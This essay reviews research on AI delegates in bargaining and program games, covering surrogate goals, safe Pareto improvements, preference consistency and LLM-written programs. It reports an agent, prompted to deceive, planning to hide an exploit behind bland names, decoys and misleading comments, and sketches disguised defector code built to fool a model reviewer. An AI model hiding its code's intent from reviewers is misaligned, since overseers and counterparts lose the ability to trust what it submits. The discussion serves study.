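Game theorists have long treated divided groups as single players. Aliceland and Bobbesia each counted as one player in the Demand Game, although real countries have factions and change governments. Duclaux and colleagues include company bylaws and government constitutions among the "programs" players can submit. A company's employees also disagree, forget things and leave, so it may seem unfair to require more unity from a language model.

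But companies have institutions that make up for this. Company rules determine who may sign a contract, and the signature commits even colleagues who have never heard of the deal. Written records preserve the contract after the person who signed it has left. The company is liable for a breach, so its managers have a reason to prevent one.

A team of agents may have none of this. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) argues that there is no deterministic way to tell apart thousands of structurally identical agents. An operator could therefore clone an agent, or swap the model behind it, and plausibly deny responsibility for what it did. The paper proposes an identity system that combines fingerprints of the model and its behaviour with a cryptographic identity and rules for delegated liability.

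Existing registries are still far from providing reliable records. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a protocol for registering agents, on three blockchains. Most registered identities were placeholders rather than working agents, and people manipulated reputations on all three in ways typical of attacks that use fake identities.

Reputation also works poorly if an agent can easily start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that could take some of the value entrusted to it, but would then lose its reputation and have to pay for a new identity. If Bob's agent can take $10,000 and replacing its reputation would cost $2,000, the threat of a bad rating won't stop it. People also face legal liability and exclusion from the market, whereas an instance normally owns nothing that a court could take.

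Bob's firm owns things, and it can keep records and decide who signs for it. The comparison with companies therefore supports treating the firm as the player, but it doesn't show that the firm's team of agents is a player. The comparison is also less useful when a breach is hard to detect. If the delegate breaks the agreement on prices, the firm can compensate Alice. But if the delegate refuses to give in to a threat to burn money, neither Alice nor a court can tell from that one refusal whether it has broken its promise to treat both threats alike.

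### When binding the delegate is enough

CliqueBot and DupocBot require the program that Alice's side reads to be the one that acts, but Bob's instances don't have to agree with one another. If Bob can bind himself to one combination of weights, prompt and scaffold for this negotiation, and stop his other instances from interfering, it doesn't matter what those instances would have done. The three-call scaffold for surrogate goals likewise lets Bob bind several instances at once, provided that every threat reaches them through it. A threatener could bypass the scaffold if a second agent read Bob's email and could make concessions on its own.

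ε-GroundedFairBot relies on more consistency, because the copy that it runs has to choose as the real delegate would. Bob can still provide this by freezing the prompt and the notes between the test and the real game.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's safe Pareto improvement does need unity within the delegate. Their proof assumes that the delegates play the modified game as they would have played the original. Suppose Bobbesia uses one instance for armed negotiations and another, with a different prompt, for unarmed ones. The armed instance would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as Aliceland's delegate does in both games, so by default Aliceland expects 0.75. In the unarmed game, if Aliceland's delegate demands with probability x and Bobbesia's with probability y, Aliceland's real expected payoff is

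1 + x − y

If the unarmed instance demands three quarters of the time, this comes to 0.5, and the "safe" improvement leaves Aliceland worse off. For the improvement to be safe, all of Bobbesia's instances would need to use the same version of the infinitely long book that recommends an action for every game.

Renegotiation programs don't depend on this assumption, because each side's default is part of the code it submits. For the basic result, it is enough that a principal can bind the delegate to that code. Foreknowledge independence requires more than Bob can promise on his own, because it also covers how hard the developer made the model bargain, perhaps a year before Bob chose it.

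## Are a language model's preferences stable enough for these results?

Bob's preferences matter in every version of the theory, but his delegate may not need preferences. CliqueBot, DupocBot, ε-GroundedFairBot and the renegotiation programs act without valuing any outcome. Evidence that language models have inconsistent preferences doesn't count against these results unless a principal lets a model make part of the program's decision.

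Sensitivity to wording counts against Oesterheld and Conitzer's safe Pareto improvement, which relies on delegates playing isomorphic games the same way. The arrangement can leave Aliceland worse off, even though its preferences haven't changed, if the other country's delegate bargains harder once the description no longer contains the word "army".

### Who needs a utility function?

An agent has a utility function if we could assign each outcome a number so that the agent always chooses the outcome with the higher number. Surrogate goals don't require the delegate to have one, even though Bob asks it to care about burnt money. A delegate that refuses every threat treats burnt money and hostile advertisements alike, even if its other choices are inconsistent. Having a utility function isn't enough either, because a delegate with one could be indifferent to burnt money and ignore Alice's new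 threat.

For any demand, Bob needs the delegate to be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal, with a fixed ratio between the costs of carrying out the two threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition concession equivalence. The delegate can meet it without any broad change to its preferences.

But the match has to hold for threats that nobody has tested, and general evidence about preferences helps there. If a model ranks outcomes consistently however they are described, we can expect it to treat a new pair of threats consistently too.

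### Do a model's choices fit one ranking?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes as short texts, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, combined the answers and looked for utilities that would explain them. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), so that

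P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the bell-curve function that turns any number into a probability. If x and y have the same average utility, the model picks each half the time. If the fraction inside the brackets is 2, it picks x about 98 percent of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

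Asking in both orders is a sensible way to find a ranking, but it hides how much the order affects each answer, which Alice needs to know. A model that always picks the first option will choose each option half the time and look indifferent. Alice sends her threat once, in one wording, so she has to deal with any effect that wording has on the answer.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured this kind of sensitivity in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion-survey questions, changing only the order of the answer options or the required reply format (a number or words). These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human survey. Asking a model for its reasons before it rated job applicants' cover letters also changed which cultural styles it seemed to favour.

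Khan and colleagues then revisited the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", it chose that option for every pair.

Both findings can be right, because a model may break ties in a consistent direction when forced to choose and still call them ties when it can. In a simple threat, Bob's delegate has to give in or refuse, so the forced choice is the closer comparison. If the delegate can also make a counter-offer or ask for more time, its choices between giving in and refusing may no longer predict what it does.

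Later findings on newer models also conflict, partly because researchers test different kinds of consistency. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored models on six axioms of utility theory. Scores on transitivity, which rules out cyclic preferences, ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. Every model scored lowest on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or removing a third option shouldn't change the choice between the other two. This weakness matters in the Demand Game, where the countries tell their delegates to leave out the armed actions and expect them to play the rest as before.

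*Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites recent tests that found widespread violations of the axioms behind expected utility, but substantially fewer when models reasoned for longer. Other researchers have constructed sets of bets and trades on which a model is guaranteed to lose money.

Some of the inconsistency is systematic. Suppose a model picks x over y 80 percent of the time and y over z 70 percent of the time. If it has one ranking, with the same random noise on every option, it should pick x over z at least 80 percent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this rule on several models and sets of questions, and in nearly all cases found more violations than chance could explain. The formula in *Utility Engineering* allows each outcome its own amount of noise, so it can account for some of these violations. But if a model has several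 rankings, as the newer paper's title suggests, a delegate could use one ranking when Alice tests it and another when she threatens it.

Even a stable ranking may not determine what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that there is a gap between models' measured utilities and their behaviour. It cites a study in which measured preferences predicted models' advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

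### The same game in other words

Isomorphic play requires a delegate to rank outcomes consistently and to recognise when two differently worded games are the same. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, call two descriptions payoff-equivalent if renaming the actions turns one game into the other with every payoff unchanged. They reanalysed an experiment by Lorè and Heydari, who had run each model 300 times on each version of a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated when the game was presented as a meeting between chief executives, but cooperated 98.7 percent of the time when it was presented as a conversation between friends. In Chicken, which has the same structure as the bargaining in the Demand Game, the rates were 0 and 99 percent.

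GPT-4 is an old model, and Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues had to read the rates off published charts. They also warn against treating stability as a sign of skill. GPT-3.5 changed less than GPT-4 between the two stories, but only because it mostly defected in both.

A more recent experiment tested another part of the isomorphism assumption, that multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number makes no difference. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had copies of the same model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". They recorded 200,000 decisions by five models.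 The last two columns of the table give the cooperation rate with the cooperative instruction minus the rate with the selfish one, in percentage points:

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across the ten scales | Effect of instruction, smallest two scales | Effect of instruction, other eight scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% and 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% and 68% | −14 | +2 |
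| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% and 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% and 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% and 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's play changed with the size of the penalties. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger. The negative numbers mean that models cooperated more when the prompt told them to be selfish, which is even stranger. Han and colleagues don't know why, and their checks don't show that the models understood the game. The interrogation story also stays the same when the penalties change, so a model that cares about more than the stated penalties has some reason to play differently. Three of the five models are the small versions in their families. Still, a principal who tells his delegate to be selfish should check what that instruction does at the stakes he has in mind.

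Stating payoffs as numbers can itself change how a model plays. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 14 models on realistic versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, with and without explicit payoffs. Adding the numbers raised the share of equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of choices that were best for the players as a group by 10.6 points. This could matter for the Demand Game, where each country tells its delegate to treat a clash of unarmed demands as worth −3. Without that instruction, the delegate would see an ordinary dispute described in words. If the instruction puts numbers in the prompt, it may change how the delegate bargains as well as the payoffs it acts on.

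*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared these differences with the randomness that makes any model answer the same question differently on different runs. Three models gave advice on risky choices that the prompt described in terms of either gains or losses. Two answers disagreed 7 percent of the time when the description was the same and 34 percent of the time when it was different. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) found a larger effect with two logically equivalent versions of a choice. Models picked option B in 4.3 percent of answers to one version and 68.8 percent of answers to the other.

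Some changes of wording don't affect the result. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), agents wrote about a named person 79.9 percent of the time under one framing and 43.5 percent under another. Win rates were 13.5 and 14.9 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment would probably have detected an effect of about $6 a game. So the size of a framing effect depends on the model, the wording and the decision, and Alice can't look it up. She could measure it for a particular delegate by changing only the story and keeping the actions and the information fixed, as *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) does for investigation tasks.

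### How much inconsistency is too much?

Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof has no room for a framing effect, but the Demand Game itself has some. Suppose Aliceland's delegate demands the desert with probability a in the armed game and x in the unarmed one, and Bobbesia's delegate does so with probabilities b and y. If the delegates choose independently, Aliceland expects 1 + a − b − 4ab by default and 1 + x − y with the new instructions. Aliceland is therefore no worse off on average if

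(a − b) − (x − y) ≤ 4ab

The left side is how much less tough Aliceland's delegate becomes relative to Bobbesia's. If the new wording raises both delegates' demands by the same amount, the left side is zero and Aliceland still gains. This could happen when both delegates run on the same model with matching prompts.

The right side is four times the probability of war. When both delegates demand a quarter of the time by default, it is 0.25, so Bobbesia's delegate could demand up to 25 percentage points more often before Aliceland regretted the deal. When both demand a tenth of the time, Aliceland can tolerate an increase of four points. The steadiest model in Han and colleagues' experiment varied by twice that, although in a different game. To use the formula, the countries also have to estimate how their delegates would have bargained, which a *safe* Pareto improvement was supposed to make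 unnecessary.

### The surrogate-goal experiment

Oesterheld and colleagues tested a narrower kind of consistency, between responses to an ordinary threat and to a threat to burn money. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then corrected and filtered them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant if he refuses, while in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

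The researchers first had to get the models to respond sensibly to ordinary threats. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would make a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers suspect that the training text contains few pointless threats, since people seldom threaten something unless they expect the other person to mind. To correct these behaviors, they wrote a long prompt that tells the model to ignore threats that don't harm the user and to give in to highly effective ones. One example it gives of a threat to ignore is an agent threatening to waste its own resources. This conflicts with a surrogate goal of preventing burnt money, so each method had to overcome that part of the prompt.

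The researchers compared four methods: a prompt that explains the surrogate goal, fine-tuning, the three-call scaffold, and the same scaffold with a model fine-tuned for the translation step. For fine-tuning on the whole task, they used 69 scenarios and kept 32 for testing. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers to ordinary threats worked better than training it on answers from the stronger GPT-4.

Their measure of success compares two probabilities in each scenario s. Let d(s) be the probability that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat, and g(s) the probability that the modified delegate gives in to the surrogate threat. The aim is to make the average of

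(g(s) − d(s))²

as small as possible. The researchers could only estimate each probability by running the model 20 times, and this creates a bias. If both true probabilities are one half, the two observed rates will usually differ anyway, and the squared difference will average 0.025. That is as much as a real gap of 16 percentage points would produce. They therefore subtracted the part that sampling noise should contribute, which means that some estimates came out slightly below zero.

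Fine-tuning did best, the scaffold did slightly worse, and the simple prompt did much worse. This order held for all the models. An average squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about three percentage points. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so its scaffold results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal also shouldn't change the delegate's other behaviour. Fine-tuning and the scaffold hardly changed how models responded to ordinary threats, but the simple prompt did. The researchers also tried irrelevant threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, to check that the delegates hadn't started giving in to every threat. Fine-tuned models and the scaffold generally passed, and the simple prompt gave mixed results.

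The largest test of side effects used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. For instance, a delegate that took its surrogate goal too literally might campaign against an artist who burns banknotes. The scaffold changed behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 percent when models could reason first and by more than 10 percent when they couldn't. Fine-tuning, which matched responses to the two threats best, changed behaviour by about 9 percent, more than the scaffold did. On tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, only the simple prompt caused substantial losses, and only for some models. The affected models included Claude 3 Opus, apparently because it refused more questions, but not GPT-4.

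The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The scenarios also make the task easier than in real life. Each surrogate threat has one obvious counterpart, and the delegate can only give in or not. A real restaurant owner could also answer rumours with an advertising campaign, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burnt money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could instead measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

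The experiment also had no threatener, only fixed threat texts, so it did not test whether an agent in Alice's position would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to burning money.

### Errors that would put Alice off

The squared difference does not distinguish a delegate that gives in too often to threats to burn money from one that gives in too rarely, though these errors have very different consequences for Alice and Bob.

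Suppose Bob's exit from the market is worth $1,000 to Alice, each threat would cost her $100 to carry out, and the delegate gives in to the advertising threat half the time. Alice then expects to gain 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450 from that threat. If the delegate gives in to the threat to burn money only 47 percent of the time, she expects to gain $417 from making it. If she knows this, she makes the advertising threat instead, and the surrogate goal does not protect Bob.

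If the delegate gives in to burnt money 53 percent of the time instead, Alice expects $483 and is willing to switch. Bob gives up his market slightly more often, but he no longer risks the advertisements. He is better off unless losing the market hurts him more than about 17 times as much as the advertisements.

Bob could try to make up for a small error with a discount, by having the delegate treat burning $100 like spending $110 on advertisements. But with the other numbers unchanged, this compensates her for a drop of less than half a percentage point in the chance that the delegate gives in. The discount is small compared with the $1,100 difference the delegate's decision makes to her, counting both the market and the cost of her threat.

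The three-call scaffold is prone to the harmful kind of error. When the first call misses a surrogate threat, the threat reaches the deciding call untranslated, and that call has instructions to ignore threats that do no harm. If the first call catches a share r of surrogate threats and everything else works perfectly, the delegate gives in with probability 0.5r instead of 0.5. The 10 percent discount is enough only if r is at least 99.1 percent. Detection failures are plausible, since some models in early trials took "burning money" as a figure of speech for wasting it.

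Because of this asymmetry, Bob would do well to make the delegate slightly more responsive to burnt money than to real harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda likewise describes a successor that cares slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one. Oesterheld and colleagues mention the alternative of making the delegate give in less often to real threats. This also gives Alice a reason to switch, but if she ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, Bob's delegate handles real threats differently from how he wanted.

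### A goal that nobody can see

Alice may doubt that an agent has a surrogate goal even if its error rate is low. People usually learn what others value by watching what they do. If an agent often acts to avoid death, observers will believe that it wants to survive. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that a surrogate goal is hard to demonstrate this way. A good surrogate goal should not affect what an agent does when nobody is threatening the agent, because acting on the goal would waste resources. Observers therefore see plenty of evidence for the agent's original goals and none for the surrogate, so they threaten the original goals.

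To illustrate with numbers from the burning-money scenarios, suppose a delegate without the surrogate goal rescues banknotes from a fire 50 percent of the time, and one with the goal does so 53 percent of the time. Alice would have to watch about 2,200 decisions to have a good chance of telling the two apart. If the goal raised the rate by nine percentage points, as it might in a fine-tuned delegate, she would need only about 240. The side effects Bob wants to avoid are therefore also what would let Alice detect the goal by watching the delegate's decisions.

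Baumann considers letting the agent spend some resources on the surrogate goal to make it credible, which requires weighing the wasted resources against the protection. Baumann thinks it would be better to make the goal visible another way, such as by building AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone. The trade-off also disappears if Alice can send test threats that the delegate can't tell from real ones.

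An earlier post by Baumann, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests reducing the interference by choosing a surrogate goal that almost never comes up by accident, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The goal could also stay dormant until a threat triggers it. The three-call scaffold works much like a dormant goal, because it passes everything except a surrogate threat to the deciding call unchanged. Alice can observe almost nothing of the scaffold in ordinary behaviour, but Bob could show her the prompts and code that contain its rules.

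Private information causes a separate problem. Suppose a newspaper owner owes Alice a favour, so that $100 worth of advertisements costs her only $60. She will prefer to threaten Bob with advertisements, even if she fully trusts his delegate to treat $100 of burnt money as equally bad. Bob can't fix this precisely, because he doesn't know about the favour. He could tell the delegate to be as worried by $60 of burnt money as by $100 of advertisements, but then everyone else could make equally effective threats with less money. Baumann describes this as a trade-off, in which deflecting more threats means bargaining from a weaker position.

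A surrogate goal that works may give the agent a reason to get rid of it. An agent that really cares about platinum spheres would prefer that nobody threatened to make them. It could drop the goal, or protect it with a second surrogate goal, and the second with a third. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this as an objection, and Baumann's post suggests that the agent could commit to not changing its values again. A commenter on the post proposed basing the goal on an event that sometimes happens naturally and is easy to prevent, so that the agent has a reason to keep the goal even when nobody threatens it. Preventing the event would take a little effort in ordinary life, and observers could see the agent doing it.

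A language model's values are usually up to its developer and its operator, so Bob may worry more about changes that other people make. But a firm rule against changes can also block useful ones. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines an AI system that is forbidden to alter its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal to limit further damage. The Center suggests allowing surrogate goals as an exception when the system can't reach any humans. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tended to be less favourable to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, although this doesn't show that they would resist a change, let alone the addition of a harmless goal.

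### Can models reason about safe Pareto improvements?

A delegate could treat equivalent threats alike and still prevent a safe Pareto improvement by making a bad commitment. For example, it might commit to demanding 60 percent before anyone has proposed a less harmful way to resolve a conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test models for mistakes like this, which it calls SPI-incompatible.

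Some of the planned tests concern what models do. A model fails if it makes or recommends a commitment that could rule out an SPI, even at the user's request, or doesn't suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable. Other tests concern how models think. Given a definition, a model may misjudge whether something is an SPI, or understand the idea but refuse to use it because of a confused argument about the other side's incentives. It may also assume a question is settled when experts dispute it, or commit itself in a high-stakes situation without looking into alternatives, despite having the time and tools to do so.

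The researchers want to start with simple conversations, move to agents that negotiate through subagents, and then to complex simulated environments. They also want to see whether simple measures help, such as putting material about SPIs in the prompt. They are looking for unambiguous mistakes, because a model can have legitimate reasons not to use an SPI. Training models to be generally wary of commitments could backfire by delaying the commitments that an SPI needs.

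There is little evidence so far. The agenda reports, from the researchers' own experience, that current models are "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. The researchers expect that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and they don't know how well results from current models will apply to later ones. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) outlines a workflow for the tests, next steps and a rough idea of which mistakes are unambiguous.

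These failures matter less in the three-call scaffold, which keeps surrogate goals out of the deciding call. If Bob instead lets the delegate choose its own commitments, the delegate has to understand why an SPI would help him and judge whether the other side will take part.

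## What happens when language models write and read each other's programs?

Bob could avoid many of these problems by having his delegate write a short program to negotiate in its place. Alice's delegate would do the same, and the two programs would play against each other. Unlike a model's billions of weights, forty lines of Python are readable to many people. If neither side can swap its program afterwards, the models take no further part, so it also no longer matters how many instances the delegate has or how the wording of a threat would have swayed them.

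Researchers began testing program games with language models in 2025. The setup is almost the same as in the original program game, except that language models write the programs and usually read them too, and a model can misread code.

### Predicting what a program will do

Until recently, programs could do little with an opponent's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which every entry received its opponent's code, but the three best entries ignored it and played at random.

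Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models do better. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines each, from a public Python library. A model read each strategy's code and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the programs to get the right answers.

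OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6 percent correct. It still got 84.2 percent after the researchers had removed the comments and replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising names like "tit for tat". Some models needed to reason step by step before answering. Mistral Small got 79.7 percent when it could do so and 40.2 percent, worse than tossing a coin, when it had to answer at once. Programs that randomise were harder to predict. All these models are old now, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

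That sounds accurate enough. With the usual payoffs, an imperfect detector needs to be right only 60 percent of the time, so a model that is right 88 percent of the time about both cooperators and defectors is well above the threshold.

But Bob's delegate might be trying to fool a reader, unlike the people who wrote the library's strategies. If Bob knows which model Alice uses, his delegate can draft twenty disguised defectors and try them all on that model. If each has an independent 12 percent chance of passing, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one does.

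### Ten chances to rewrite

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, play against each other. A match had ten stages. In each stage, both agents described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program, and the programs then played ten rounds of a game. Before writing, each agent saw the program its opponent had used in the previous stage. As in a program game, each program also received the opponent's current source code as text while running.

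The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Every prompt instructed the agent to maximise its score. Some added that it should do so cooperatively and without deceit, and others that it could deceive its opponent where this helped.

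All types of agent generally scored highest against the cooperative agents. The cooperative agents lost some points to the others, but the researchers describe the exploitation as moderate, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. GPT-4o classified how each program responded to the opponent's previous one. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences. The deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often, and only they used feints with any frequency. After the first stage, 9.9 percent of programs did not respond to the opponent's previous program.

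The agents were reacting to each other, but their programs used the opponent's source code mostly in the first stage and little after that. The researchers found this by tracing how the code flowed through each program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which depends only on past moves.

This weakens the experiment as evidence for program equilibrium, because tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even between players who can't read each other's programs. A single round would be a better test of whether models write programs that cooperate because of the other program's code.

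A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer. Without agreeing on a text first, pairs of agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program that was supposed to cooperate with similar code. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves. Two CliqueBots whose code differed by a single space would have defected throughout. However, the instructions also recommended starting with cooperation and falling back on tit for tat, so it's unclear how much comparing code contributed to the cooperation.

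The researchers simulated populations in which more successful types of agent spread, to see which would last. In the Coin Game, agents told only to maximise their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. Reading each other's code didn't guarantee that the cooperative type would win.

### A clause that looks like caution

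One deceptive agent left a record of its plan. In the ninth stage of a Coin Game, it noticed that its opponent's program always followed the same greedy rule, and decided to simulate the opponent's next move and pick the best reply. It also wanted to hide this. The plan was to reuse the opponent's own helper functions so that the code would look familiar, give the simulation bland names, add a decoy function, and describe the whole thing in comments as a slightly improved greedy rule. (The prompt had invited this kind of deception.)

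The finished program has neither the decoy nor the comments. A careful reader would find the loop that tries each move against the predicted reply. The opponent could never see the plan, though, because the agents exchanged only code.

Does Alice need to see the plan? In a program game, payoffs depend only on what the programs do, so she doesn't have to know why Bob's delegate chose its program as long as she understands what the program will do to hers. A short program can make even that difficult:

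```
CarefulBot, given the opponent's source code:
    if the opponent's text is longer than 4,000 characters:
        defect            (too long to check safely)
    with probability 0.05: cooperate and stop
    otherwise: run the opponent on CarefulBot's source code
               and do what it does
```

Without its first condition, CarefulBot would be ε-GroundedFairBot. If Alice's program has 5,000 characters, CarefulBot always defects against it. A model asked whether CarefulBot cooperates with cooperators would probably still say yes. The length limit looks prudent, and CarefulBot would pass a test against any short cooperative program. If Alice's 5,000-character program cooperates because a model gave CarefulBot a good report, Alice gets −1 and Bob gets 3.

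She can protect herself by asking only what CarefulBot does when it receives exactly her text. Running it once on that text would reveal the defection. DupocBot would avoid the trap too, because it looks for a proof about its own match. A language model can also get the right answer if it counts the characters, but nothing guarantees that it will. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's accuracy figures are little evidence of how models handle this kind of trap, because they concern behaviour against one very simple opponent.

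Bob's delegate may have picked 4,000 because long programs are hard to check, or because it expected Alice's program to be longer. The reason makes no difference in a single game, but it can matter a lot for a safe Pareto improvement. Alice can read the default demand in a renegotiation program, but foreknowledge independence also depends on what the delegate would have written if it had expected her to stay out. To find that out, she has to examine the model that wrote the program, and she faces the same difficulties with weights, tests and interpretability as before.

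### Reading code in order to beat it

A model can also read its opponent's code to find the best reply. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, built a training method on this. They hold one agent's program fixed while o4-mini reads it and writes a program for the other agent. The new program plays against the fixed one, and o4-mini revises it using written feedback on errors and results. Then the agents swap roles. At the end, the method returns the pair of programs with the highest combined score.

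The tasks involved no conflict of interest. Three were small coordination games in which both players always receive the same payoff, and the programs quickly found the best outcome in each. In one of these games, each player gets 11 if both choose the first action but loses 30 if one of them chooses the second instead. The fourth task, in which two agents on a grid had to pick up food together, was harder. Their average score fluctuated and then fell, so the method returned the programs from the 16th step. Lin and colleagues compared the results with the best achievable scores but not with any other method.

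They present this as a practical form of program equilibrium, but the model reads the other program only while writing its own, and the final programs don't read each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this difference would prevent cooperation.

In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model is given its opponents' source code, or a summary if there are too many programs to fit in the prompt, and writes a best response. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a model writes one program that all the agents in a social dilemma share. No agent can submit a different program, so this setup removes the temptation to defect, which Alice and Bob still face because they choose their programs separately.

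Reading a program's source code can make it considerably easier to beat. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote programs to beat fixed opponents in four competitive games. They worked with the rules alone, with the rules and a reconstruction of the opponent's program, or with the opponent's true source code. Every model won most often with the true code and least often with the rules alone, and the weaker models gained most.

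Keeping the code secret would only partly protect Bob. Models reconstructed the hidden programs only by watching them play and testing them against opponents the models supplied. Across 75 programs, the reconstructions by twelve models closed between 34 and 72 percent of the gap in behaviour between a simple starting program and the hidden one. However, the hidden programs did nothing to conceal their strategies and didn't adapt to being tested.

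Language models do not always win more often when they can read an opponent's code. *CodeClash* (2025) let three models see each other's programs between rounds of Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a computer's memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened its opponent's code in 99.3 percent of rounds and won slightly less often than without access. GPT-5 opened it in 12.8 percent of rounds, and its share of wins rose by 7.8 percentage points.

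If Bob's program is like DupocBot, he has less to fear from opponents who read it, because they will find no better reply than cooperating. The programs in the competitive games lacked this protection because their designers built them to beat opponents who hadn't read them.

### Policies in plain language

If a language model will read the programs anyway, players could write their policies in ordinary language instead of code. Glass tried this with a game in which one player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally with the recipient or takes all of it. Each player submits a short document, and Claude Opus 4.6 reads both to work out what the dictator's policy implies for that recipient. Each of nine policies played dictator against all nine policies, including itself, which required 81 decisions.

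The winner, Mirror, shares with a recipient if and only if the recipient would share with it. The policy "I always TAKE" came last, and "I always SHARE" second to last. Judging the same pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. Glass's readers therefore had little trouble with differences in wording that would make CliqueBot fail.

Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right, and sometimes there is no right answer. When Mirror meets Mirror, the text of their policies allows both to share or both to take. The judge chose sharing, reasoning that reciprocal strategies are cooperative by nature. That result depends on how the judge tends to read such policies, and another judge could decide otherwise. By contrast, Löb's theorem guarantees that two copies of DupocBot cooperate.

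In this game, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, so it loses far more by being misread than by misreading someone else. An interpreter can also refuse to read a policy. Safety filters flagged one harmless policy as a cybersecurity risk and blocked eight of Claude Fable 5's decisions, which an older model made instead.

Programs that read each other correctly can still fail to cooperate. One policy, Cooperation coalition, punishes players who share with defectors, including those who share with everyone. Another, Chivalry, punishes anyone who would take from a player who always shares. Both policies allow cooperation, but they take from each other because their rules conflict over how to treat a third player who always shares. More transparency wouldn't resolve that conflict, since each policy already reads the other correctly.

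Glass's tournament appears to be the closest experiment so far to one in which agents show each other their system prompts. It leaves out a major difficulty, because the judge applies each policy directly and no separate agent has to follow it. If Bob shows Alice his delegate's prompt, she still has to predict how the delegate will respond to it. She would have predicted wrongly for the models that cooperated more when their prompt told them to be selfish.

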